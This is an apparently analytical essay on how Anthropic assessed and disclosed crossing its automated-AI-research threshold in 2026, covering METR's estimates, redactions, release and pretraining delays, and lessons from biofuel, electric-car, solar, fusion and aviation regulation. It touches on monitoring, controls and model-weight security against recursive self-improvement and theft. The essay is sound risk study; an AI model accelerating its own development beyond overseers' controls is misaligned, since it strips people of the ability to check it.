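A more direct indicator appeared in the summer, when Anthropic reported that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the result.

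Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output falls well short of doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Researchers improve algorithms, but models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. And researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple version of Cotra's model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Combining this with Anthropic's illustration, in which half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, gives

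overall pace = (1 + √u) / 2,

where u is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour.

| Multiplier on researchers' labour | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra estimates that the overall pace of progress doubles when labour rises by a factor of four to nine at first, and perhaps ten after several months, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The exact numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has tested well, but they suggest that a company tracking its researchers' productivity would see a large change well before the overall pace had doubled, which would make productivity a useful leading indicator.

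### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic believed it had not yet doubled the speed of that work. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it than before. Its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, so it had to rely more on indirect measures of pace.

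The public version gave a firmer impression than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. It suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

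METR was right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such measurement. An accurate summary would have said that the company might be on either side of the threshold. A regulator who read "less than a factor of 2" could easily have concluded that action could still wait.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible, though less than likely, that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

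### METR's estimate

METR also estimated the pace itself. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

The main analysis used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

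METR offered two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. The company's policy compares the current pace with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, so a slow period would be the wrong baseline.

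If we take the main interval at face value and assume the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the pace had more than doubled is about 37 percent when centred on METR's estimate and about 56 percent when centred on the middle of the interval. Even with 11 weeks of privileged access, the benchmark evidence put the odds that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold close to even. METR also had other evidence, and most of its team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but the team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

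The cause of the acceleration was even harder to measure. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls using emoji reactions, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly gave this very little weight, though the figure happens to be close to the multiplier that Cotra's reasoning would require.

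Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable if the policy only requires a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI. But the policy also requires the pace to be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's figures may fall short of that. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. At the same 80 percent share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet this requirement. This calculation relies more on METR's guess than METR would, and the result changes if progress would have slowed without AI. Still, people could accept every number in the assessment and disagree about whether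 Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its account of the threshold changed in successive versions of its securities filing. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version, on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

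In the third version, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had decided it had met the threshold. The company explained that it had considered how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected of future models, and had not relied on observations of current ones. It removed an earlier line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but kept its admission that it had missed an acceleration before. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

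The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and was not close to being able to replace its research staff. This is compatible with the company's statement the next day, because the system card concerns a particular model and the statement concerns where the company expects its research to go. But the two may have confused anyone who assumed that a model either passes or fails a threshold.

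The expectation clause was useful here because, as Anthropic acknowledged in the filing, much of the evidence on acceleration comes from lagging indicators, and the measured pace was too uncertain to settle the question. Without the clause, Anthropic could have kept arguing over whether the right number was 1.7 or 2.1 while its research continued to accelerate.

The filing was also an unusually good place to make the disclosure. American securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements to investors, and regulators can read the filing too, so Anthropic could not easily tell investors one thing about how near automated research was and regulators another. The drawback is that a filing is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

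### What remained secret

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts of metrics for future models, which are the most relevant evidence for a decision based on expectations. It also included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration and, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could indicate where a redaction mattered, but could not disclose what had been redacted.

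Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions with much the same argument that Pip White later gave the UK parliamentary committee, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. METR noted that the redactions forced readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Even METR's access had limits, as it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. One of the most helpful facts it received was when each model became available to most employees, which let it put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. Anthropic or another developer could probably publish such dates, after a delay, without revealing any method.

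### The delays announced in November

On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei announced several measures that news reports tended to conflate. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, makes clear that the six weeks apply to the start of training for a later generation. The pause in releases is a separate decision with no stated end date.

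| Decision | What it applies to | Reason given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | The next generation of frontier model | Better security for model weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pause in general releases | New frontier models, with some launches pushed back | Classifiers against misuse were below the standard that stronger models need | Until the classifiers improve |
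| Limited internal use | One frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |

Anthropic's general purpose was to ensure that safety and security measures keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause did not affect models that customers were already using. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay in pretraining if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.

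Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may be the biggest sacrifice among the measures, since those people will not be improving the next model. The company's embedded evaluators now came from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

The faster the company would otherwise have progressed, the more progress it loses to the six-week delay. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. At twice that pace, it grows by a factor of about 1.7, so the delay loses as much progress as twelve weeks would at the normal pace. Both figures overstate the loss, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait to start the training run.

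Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a more careful company would be worth more in the long run, or that a model requiring such precautions must be very capable. Rumours also circulated that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption, though some experts dismissed them as overblown. One morning's trading isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but it does suggest that a short delay need not scare off investors. The fear that it will is a common excuse for not delaying.

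### Did the expectation clause bring action forward?

Anthropic announced the delays 20 days after it disclosed that it had met the threshold, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. Amodei's reasons for pausing releases concerned misuse, which has little to do with automated research. The delay in pretraining is easier to connect to the threshold, since a company would want stronger security and better alignment before handing research over to AI. Amodei described that decision as proactive and not a response to any specific safety or security incident. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have delayed pretraining without the finding of 10 November.

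The clause also seems to have taken effect late. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Anthropic didn't declare it met until almost four months after that date. In August the company's own central estimate was just below two. If it expected AI's contribution to keep growing, as most people in the field did, it should have expected a doubling soon, which would have been enough under the policy's "observe or expect" wording.

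Anthropic has a few possible defences. It thought its estimate was probably too high, and it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup. The policy had also become stricter in July, and it requires the acceleration to look likely to increase further if the trend continues. These are fair reasons for doubting in August that the company had crossed the threshold, but weaker reasons for doubting that it would cross within a year. A planner who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on a 10 percent chance of crossing.

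An earlier decision would have mattered only if it had changed what the company did. The three months between the August report and the November finding were significant, since effective compute would have nearly tripled in that time at the doubled pace in Anthropic's illustration. But some of the work planned for the threshold went ahead without the finding. Anthropic's automated system for attacking its weapons safeguards was already outperforming outside testers in October, and METR had started work inside the company two days before the August report appeared. A finding that a threshold has been met is most valuable when it forces a company to do something it would otherwise put off, and Anthropic had planned most of the work its policy ties to this threshold anyway.

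The best argument in Anthropic's favor is that it has made sacrifices without waiting for proof. Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. By September, he had concluded that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that the company had to slow down. He says it would stop entirely if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic also opened its records to an evaluator that contradicted the emphasis of Anthropic's public report, which few companies in any industry would do voluntarily.

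Critics reply that the measures are far too small for the danger the company describes. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A six-week delay would then be a modest fraction of the time left. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which goes well beyond a 14-day wait.

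The critics argue persuasively that the response was too small. If Anthropic believes its own forecast that AI could take over the work of large research teams in early 2027, the security and alignment work that justified a delay in November was also urgent in August. The critics are less persuasive when they treat the delays as worthless, because six weeks is enough time to fix known problems in classifiers or monitoring, and a company that has delayed once and seen its share price rise will find it easier to delay again. Neither side can settle the argument with public evidence while the forecasts remain redacted. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least let an outsider compare its expectations with its actions.

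### How much to infer from companies' own accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models under precautionary safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI still designated and released Astra soon after a two-week pause. These cases are good evidence that it is feasible for companies to act before a threshold is confirmed, at least with actions of this size. None of the cases involved a delay of a year or more, which protection against state-backed theft might require.

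These four cases are poor evidence of how often such actions are justified. The outside results on Astra clearly support the decision to act, but the two biology cases remain unresolved, and the AI research case depends on a forecast whose date has not yet arrived. Even if all four precautions had proved justified and the cases were independent, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 53 percent, because at that rate four justified precautions in a row would occur about 5 percent of the time.

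These cases provide even less information about misses, because companies announce the precautions they take but seldom the ones they considered and rejected. The exception is Anthropic, which told investors that it had failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened. It did so in a document where omitting a material risk could have led to a lawsuit. A regulator that wanted to learn about misses could require companies to record each time they judged a threshold to be close, whether or not they acted.

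Outside reviews help, but how much depends on their terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions during the publication process. But if companies can veto reviews, readers see only the ones companies did not veto. METR's November assessment had better terms because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. The public knows from METR's disclosure that forecasts of future models exist and that it has not seen them.

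## How energy policy has planned around uncertain technologies

Energy regulators have often written rules for technologies that did not yet work commercially. Their forecasts are mostly public, and the outcomes are known for three of the four technologies in this section, so outsiders can compare the two. They can't yet do this with AI companies' forecasts of future models.

### The cellulosic biofuel mandate

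In 2007 the US Congress required fuel companies to buy rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from switchgrass, farm waste and similar plant matter. According to *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Williams, 2013), a federal appeals court ruling on the programme, nobody was making the fuel commercially at the time. Congress nevertheless set targets of 100 million gallons for 2010, 250 million for 2011 and 500 million for 2012. The target rose to 1.75 billion gallons for 2014, according to the National Chicken Council's *Renewable Fuel Standards (RFS) Volumes*.

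Congress knew that its targets for cellulosic fuel might be wrong, so it included a way to lower them. By 30 November each year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must project the following year's production of cellulosic fuel, based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. If the projection is below the target, EPA must lower the target to match and offer waiver credits that companies can buy in place of the fuel.

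| Year | Target set in 2007 | EIA's projection | EPA's projection | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | about 0.02 |

The figures are in millions of gallons, but the targets are adjusted for energy content, so the columns are not exactly comparable. The last figure comes from *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013), a legal blog post that puts 2012 output at 22,000 gallons. EPA had cut that year's target by 98 percent, but its projection was still almost 400 times actual output.

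This was an easy task compared with forecasting AI capabilities. EPA had to look only one year ahead, at a short list of known plants. EPA and EIA used the same list, but EIA assumed that a commercial plant would run at 25 percent of capacity in its first year, while EPA relied more on the start-up dates that the plants' owners gave. Those owners had predicted significant production for 2011 but produced none.

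Refiners bore the cost and complained of having to buy credits for "phantom gallons". EPA lists the 2012 credit price as $0.78. At that price, covering the whole reduced requirement with credits would have cost the industry about $8 million, compared with $390 million for the original target. The yearly correction therefore removed most of the cost of Congress's forecast error, but refiners still had to pay for the error in EPA's own forecast.

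### What the 2013 ruling means for rules that run on forecasts

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, challenged the 2012 projection in court. EPA had written that it wanted to balance the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and that a low figure might depress the market for the fuel. Because of this explanation, the court found in January 2013 that EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy", and it rejected the projection. Although Congress wanted to promote cellulosic fuel, it had written this clause to protect refiners from having to buy fuel that did not exist. Williams therefore read "projected volume" as a prediction of what would happen.

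A footnote makes the idea of neutrality precise. EPA may not plan for its overestimates, each weighted by its likelihood, to add up to more than its underestimates. If X is actual output and x is the projection, a neutral projection satisfies

E[max(x − X, 0)] = E[max(X − x, 0)],

which is true only if x is the mean of X. Suppose a new plant has an 80 percent chance of producing nothing and a 20 percent chance of producing 10 million gallons. The neutral projection is 2 million gallons, and it will be too high four times out of five. Two years of zero output therefore did not prove that EPA was biased. They did make its method harder to defend, and the court observed that a predictive method can look more arbitrary the longer an agency keeps using it.

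The ruling still allows a rule to treat the two kinds of error differently. The readiness rule for safeguards favours acting early when being late would do more harm than being early, but the planner adds this caution when choosing a date, after the forecast is made. If the forecaster adds caution as well, it gets counted twice. In the earlier example with a 24-month median, a forecaster who shortened the median to 18 months to be safe would move the readiness date from month 11 to month 8, and nobody reading the forecast could tell how much of the urgency came from evidence.

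An AI law that relies on forecasts should therefore require an unbiased probability distribution of arrival dates, and state separately how probable a danger must be before anyone has to act. Mixing the two could also be legally risky. If a law required only a projection, a regulator that admitted to predicting early arrival as a precaution would be in much the same position as EPA was in the 2013 case. That ruling interprets only one phrase in one statute, however, and Congress can tell an agency to err on the side of caution.

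The court allowed regulators to force technology forward. It had earlier upheld a diesel engine standard that relied on unfinished technology, because EPA had identified the major steps and given plausible reasons to think the industry could complete them in time. In such cases, the companies under pressure could do the work themselves. Refiners, however, could do nothing to make a cellulosic plant succeed, and Williams paraphrased the government's message to the producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." This problem is smaller for AI rules, since a developer that must build a safeguard by a certain date employs many of the people who could build it.

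Correcting the mandate every year has kept it workable but made it hard to plan around. By 2024 the same court, the D.C. Circuit (2024), had resolved challenges to the fuel requirements for every year from 2010 to 2019. Biofuel producers argued that the cuts were too large, while oil companies argued that they were too small. In 2023 EPA projected 1.09 billion cellulosic credits for 2024, by then mostly for biogas from landfills and similar sources rather than liquid fuel. Production fell short again, and EPA (2025) partly waived the 2024 requirement in July 2025, six months after the year ended.

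A late waiver of a fuel requirement is tolerable because a government can lower a refiner's bill afterwards, but a late AI safeguard can't undo the theft of a model. EPA could count the fuel plants, which took years to build, and measure their output in gallons. An AI regulator would have much less evidence, so it should not expect its one-year forecasts to be more accurate than EPA's were.

### California's electric cars

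California's zero-emission vehicle mandate applied to companies that could at least try to meet it. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required large manufacturers to make 2 percent of their new cars for the state emission-free from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. The rule initially applied to seven carmakers, which could pay $5,000 for each car they fell short. The board was to review the rule every two years.

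*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) draws on about 50 interviews to show how little evidence supported the forecast behind the mandate. Staff at the California Air Resources Board had concluded in an internal report that battery cars did not offer much promise. In January 1990, General Motors unveiled the Impact, a prototype with a claimed range of 124 miles on a charge. Staff members drove it and were extremely impressed. They estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a petrol car, or at most $3,500 more, but did not seriously study whether drivers would want one. A board member pointed out that owners might have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months, but nobody seconded his motion to drop the mandate.

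General Motors chairman Roger Smith said in a speech that the company had accomplished about two-thirds of what it needed for a marketable electric car, and that the battery pack would last only about 20,000 miles. Yet many people in government and environmental groups remembered the speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996. AI companies that announce loosely worded timelines should expect people to remember them as promises too.

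The carmakers opposed the mandate only mildly. It was eight years away, and the reviews gave them a chance to negotiate. A review clause makes an uncertain rule easier to adopt, but it also gives companies a reason to put their effort into the review rather than the technology.

In August 1995 the board asked four battery experts whether batteries would be ready for 1998. In December they reported that only improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be, and that better types, including lithium-ion, could reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In exchange, the seven carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide, test advanced batteries in vehicles on the road, and show the board their product plans every two years.

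The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* comes close to weighing the harm of requiring electric cars too early against the harm of delaying them. The old rule would have required about 50,000 electric cars in 2001, but even an optimistic forecast had GM Ovonics making only 20,000 advanced battery packs a year by then. The board feared that disappointing cars would put buyers off and set the programme back by far more than five years. Delay meant slightly higher emissions until 2007, which the board expected the carmakers' nationwide programme to offset fully by 2010. The board also accepted that some small businesses might fail because they had counted on the 1998 requirement. The delay therefore harmed businesses that had believed the regulator's mistaken forecast, while giving relief to the carmakers that had doubted it.

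The board also weakened the 2003 requirement. *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) records that in 1998 the board began giving partial credit to very clean cars that still produced some emissions. Battery cars did not reach 10 percent of new sales in California until about 2022, so the mandate was nearly two decades too early.

Some people still call the mandate a policy failure, while others credit it with starting a revolution in clean cars. The motoring journalist Cogan (2022) argues that the momentum of those early years led to today's electric vehicles. The board had similarly said in 1996 that the mandate had already produced significant advances. This is plausible, since battery makers had a date and a market to work towards. But modern car batteries also benefited greatly from battery development for laptops and phones, and nobody can say how fast they would have improved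 without the mandate.

The mandate was a bad forecast, but it may still have been a good incentive. A regulator can set an ambitious date to make companies try harder, as long as it doesn't treat that date as its estimate of when they will succeed. A law requiring AI developers to protect their models against state-backed theft by 2029 might speed up that work. But anyone planning for such a theft would still need a separate, neutral estimate of when the protection will exist.

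California could relax its deadline because the delay meant only a few years of slightly dirtier air. Relaxing the deadline for an AI safeguard doesn't postpone the danger, which depends on how fast the models improve. Reviews every two years would also be too slow for models that improve from month to month.

### Solar power and experience curves

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expected about 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The agency describes its outlooks as scenarios based on stated policies rather than as forecasts. That defence is fair for a single edition but less convincing for a series of outlooks that were too low for years.

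Cost projections were just as far off. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections, from models used in climate policy, of the annual fall in the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent and none was above 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23 percent and the actual rate a fall of about 80 percent, so a planner who relied on the average would have expected a system to cost almost four times as much in 2020 as it did.

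Way and colleagues favour forecasts based on experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it people have made. If Q is cumulative production, then

cost = a × Q^(−b),

and each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). For solar panels, that fraction has been roughly 20 percent. Going from 23 to 244 gigawatts takes 3.4 doublings, which should reduce the cost by a little over half. The curve contains no dates, however. A forecaster who combined the right curve with the International Energy Agency's outlook would have predicted the right cost for 244 gigawatts and expected it 14 years too late.

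Experience curves and similar methods have also done better than experts in a direct test. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods that extrapolate past data. The statistical methods' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 90 percent ranges were much more likely to contain it. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

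These results support extending measured trends in AI, where most forecasters have also underestimated progress recently, but they apply only where there is a trend to extend. Cellulosic fuel had no commercial output in 2010, so EPA had to rely on the producers' plans. AI benchmarks and time horizons are like solar power, with years of data. A model's ability to guide a novice through building a weapon is more like cellulosic fuel, because nobody has a reliable series of measurements. Solar panels are also an unusually favourable case, because factories make them by the million. Nuclear reactors, which companies build one at a time, became more expensive with experience in the United States and France.

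Solar power became cheap sooner than forecast, and the costs of that error are hard to trace. Some utilities presumably built fossil-fuel plants they would not have built had they expected this. Governments that fixed subsidies in advance also paid too much when costs fell faster than planned, and in Germany electricity customers covered the bill. From 2009, Germany based its subsidy cuts for new panels on how many had recently been installed, which required no forecast. A surge in installations automatically led to a larger cut.

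Testing AI models after each fixed increase in effective compute works in a similar way, but AI can be deployed faster and less visibly than solar panels. Panels take time to manufacture and install, so policymakers have years to adjust even if a forecast is bad, and anyone can see them. A new AI model can reach millions of users on the day of its release, or a company can use it for internal research without the public knowing that it exists.

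### Fusion

Fusion power is the only technology in this section that is not yet in use. Nobody generates electricity from it, as Axios' *Fusion energy poised for simpler U.S. review* (2026) points out, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already chosen how to regulate it. In 2009 the commissioners asserted authority over commercial fusion but told their staff to wait until deployment was more predictable before spending much effort on rules. The proposed rule that followed, NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), describes 29 American fusion companies with a wide variety of designs. Waiting seems to have been right, because anyone writing rules in 2009 would have had to guess at many of those designs.

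A 2019 law ended the wait by requiring the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules covering fusion by 31 December 2027. In January 2023, NRC staff offered three options. The NRC could regulate fusion machines much as it regulates fission plants. It could use its lighter rules for byproduct material, which already cover devices such as industrial irradiators. Or it could start with the lighter rules and later develop criteria for moving some designs to the stricter ones. The commissioners chose the second option that April.

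The NRC commissioners' choice depended on a forecast of how dangerous fusion machines would be, and hardly at all on when they would arrive. The proposed rule covers "near-term" machines, but the NRC defines that phrase by physical characteristics rather than by date. The machines contain no fissile material, and their reactions stop on their own if something goes wrong. They need no active cooling after shutdown to keep radioactive material confined, and a credible accident would give people outside the site only a low dose. A machine that fits this description could come under the same rule in 2028 or in 2048. If the staff expect a design with substantially greater hazards, they are to notify the commissioners and recommend a response.

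Capability thresholds based on what a model can do follow the same logic. But physicists can work out how a fusion reaction will stop before anyone builds the machine, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

The NRC's schedule for later rules resembles an if-then commitment. In a March report to Congress, NRC (2026) pairs industry milestones with actions the agency will take. It expects to issue new guidance within a year of the first commercial fusion machine starting up, which the industry expects as early as 2028. It plans to begin a rule on certifying mass-produced designs only after such a machine has operated successfully. Meanwhile, it is training inspectors and checking its safety software. This work is inexpensive and will be useful whenever fusion arrives.

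The main rule is not yet final. NRC staff sent a draft to the commissioners in December 2024, and the agency published it for comment in February 2026. Axios reported in May that the final version could come as soon as the autumn, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. CATF, a clean energy advocacy group, does not expect it until 2027, and the NRC has promised it by December of that year.

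States can license fusion machines in the meantime. Tennessee became the first to adopt its own fusion regulations in June, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). On 31 August the state announced a licence for Type One Energy, which can now begin building at the Bull Run site near Oak Ridge. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reports that the company plans to start with a prototype and expects its 400-megawatt power plant to be fully running by 2034.

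It is too soon to say whether the NRC acted too early, but a mistake would cost little. The agency estimates that the rule will cost federal and state regulators about $858,000 to implement and bring $2.24 million in benefits, partly because companies will find it easier to apply. If commercial fusion slips by another 20 years, regulators will have spent that money on rules that few people used. But if the first machine starts up in early 2028, the final rule may come only weeks before it, though the existing rules for byproduct material would still apply.

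Regulators also get advance warning of fusion, because a company needs a site, a licence and years of construction before it can switch on a machine. If the company then loses control of the plasma, the reaction ends. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can therefore safely wait to learn from the first commercial machine before writing its next rule. An AI developer can train a more capable model in an existing data centre, and a stolen model will keep working. An AI regulator could safely wait for the first model to cross a threshold only if it had good reason to think that model would not itself cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

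## How aviation separates predicted from demonstrated performance

Aircraft makers regularly ask regulators to trust designs that no airline has used. Regulators usually want a record of past performance before they grant a permission, and reserve forecasts for planning. The Boeing 777 was an important exception. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed it to fly far from any airport based on analysis and testing, before it had carried a paying passenger.

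### Two engines and a long way to land

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops, the crew must reach an airport while the other still works. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* traces American limits on how far airliners may fly from a landing site to 1936, when operators had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time from an airport for aircraft with two or three engines. The FAA exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964.

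As jet engines became far more reliable, the FAA began to relax its limit on how many minutes from an airport two-engine airplanes could fly. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) dates the 120-minute limit to 1985 and the 180-minute limit to 1988. ETOPS originally stood for extended range operations with two-engine airplanes.

| Permitted time from an airport | Experience normally required | Highest rate of engine shutdowns in flight |
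|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours |
| 180 minutes | At least a year of reliable 120-minute flights | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours |

At a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the remaining engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion. At 0.02, it has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of stopping during a three-hour one. The stricter rate more than offsets the extra hour, leaving a margin somewhat like the safety buffers in AI companies' policies. These figures assume that the engines fail independently, which isn't true if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both.

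The experience took a long time to collect. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying 12 hours a day would need almost three years to reach 250,000 engine-hours.

### The 777's substitute for experience

Boeing proposed that the FAA approve the 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport on the day it certified the aircraft, without waiting for a service record. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out five kinds of evidence to replace that record, and the FAA considered none of them sufficient alone.

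Boeing first had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had required only that an aircraft survive a shutdown, so prevention had not been a major aim. Boeing also had to list the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft, and show how the new design avoided each one.

One engine of each type then ran through the equivalent of 3,000 flights on the ground. The FAA chose 3,000 because, on aircraft it had already evaluated for ETOPS, 99 percent of the problems that shut down engines had appeared within that many flights. For each engine type, an aircraft also made 1,000 flights that imitated airline service, at least half of them with a heavily used engine. Failures in testing had to be similar in kind and frequency to those of aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.

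The last requirement was a system for reporting and fixing problems, which had to stay in place for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. A test engine also had to be run more than any engine in the fleet, so that it would wear out first. The 777 would fly its 250,000 engine-hours under close watch after approval, rather than before approval as an ordinary aircraft had to.

A board drawn from many FAA offices reviewed the evidence. If a serious failure in testing called for a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or grant a shorter distance. Even after the FAA approved the design, each airline had to show that its own maintenance and procedures were good enough before using it on long routes.

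Two of the seven parties that commented on the plan opposed 180-minute approval without airline experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 if the engine used new technology. Another commenter wanted the FAA to keep a numerical limit on shutdowns, with a sound method for showing that the aircraft met it.

The FAA refused to set a number because the tests were too short to measure a shutdown rate. If an engine runs for T hours without a shutdown, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/T. A thousand two-hour flights on two engines produce 4,000 engine-hours, so even with no shutdowns they would rule out only rates above 0.75 per 1,000 hours, almost 40 times the limit of 0.02. Demonstrating a rate of 0.02 would take 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

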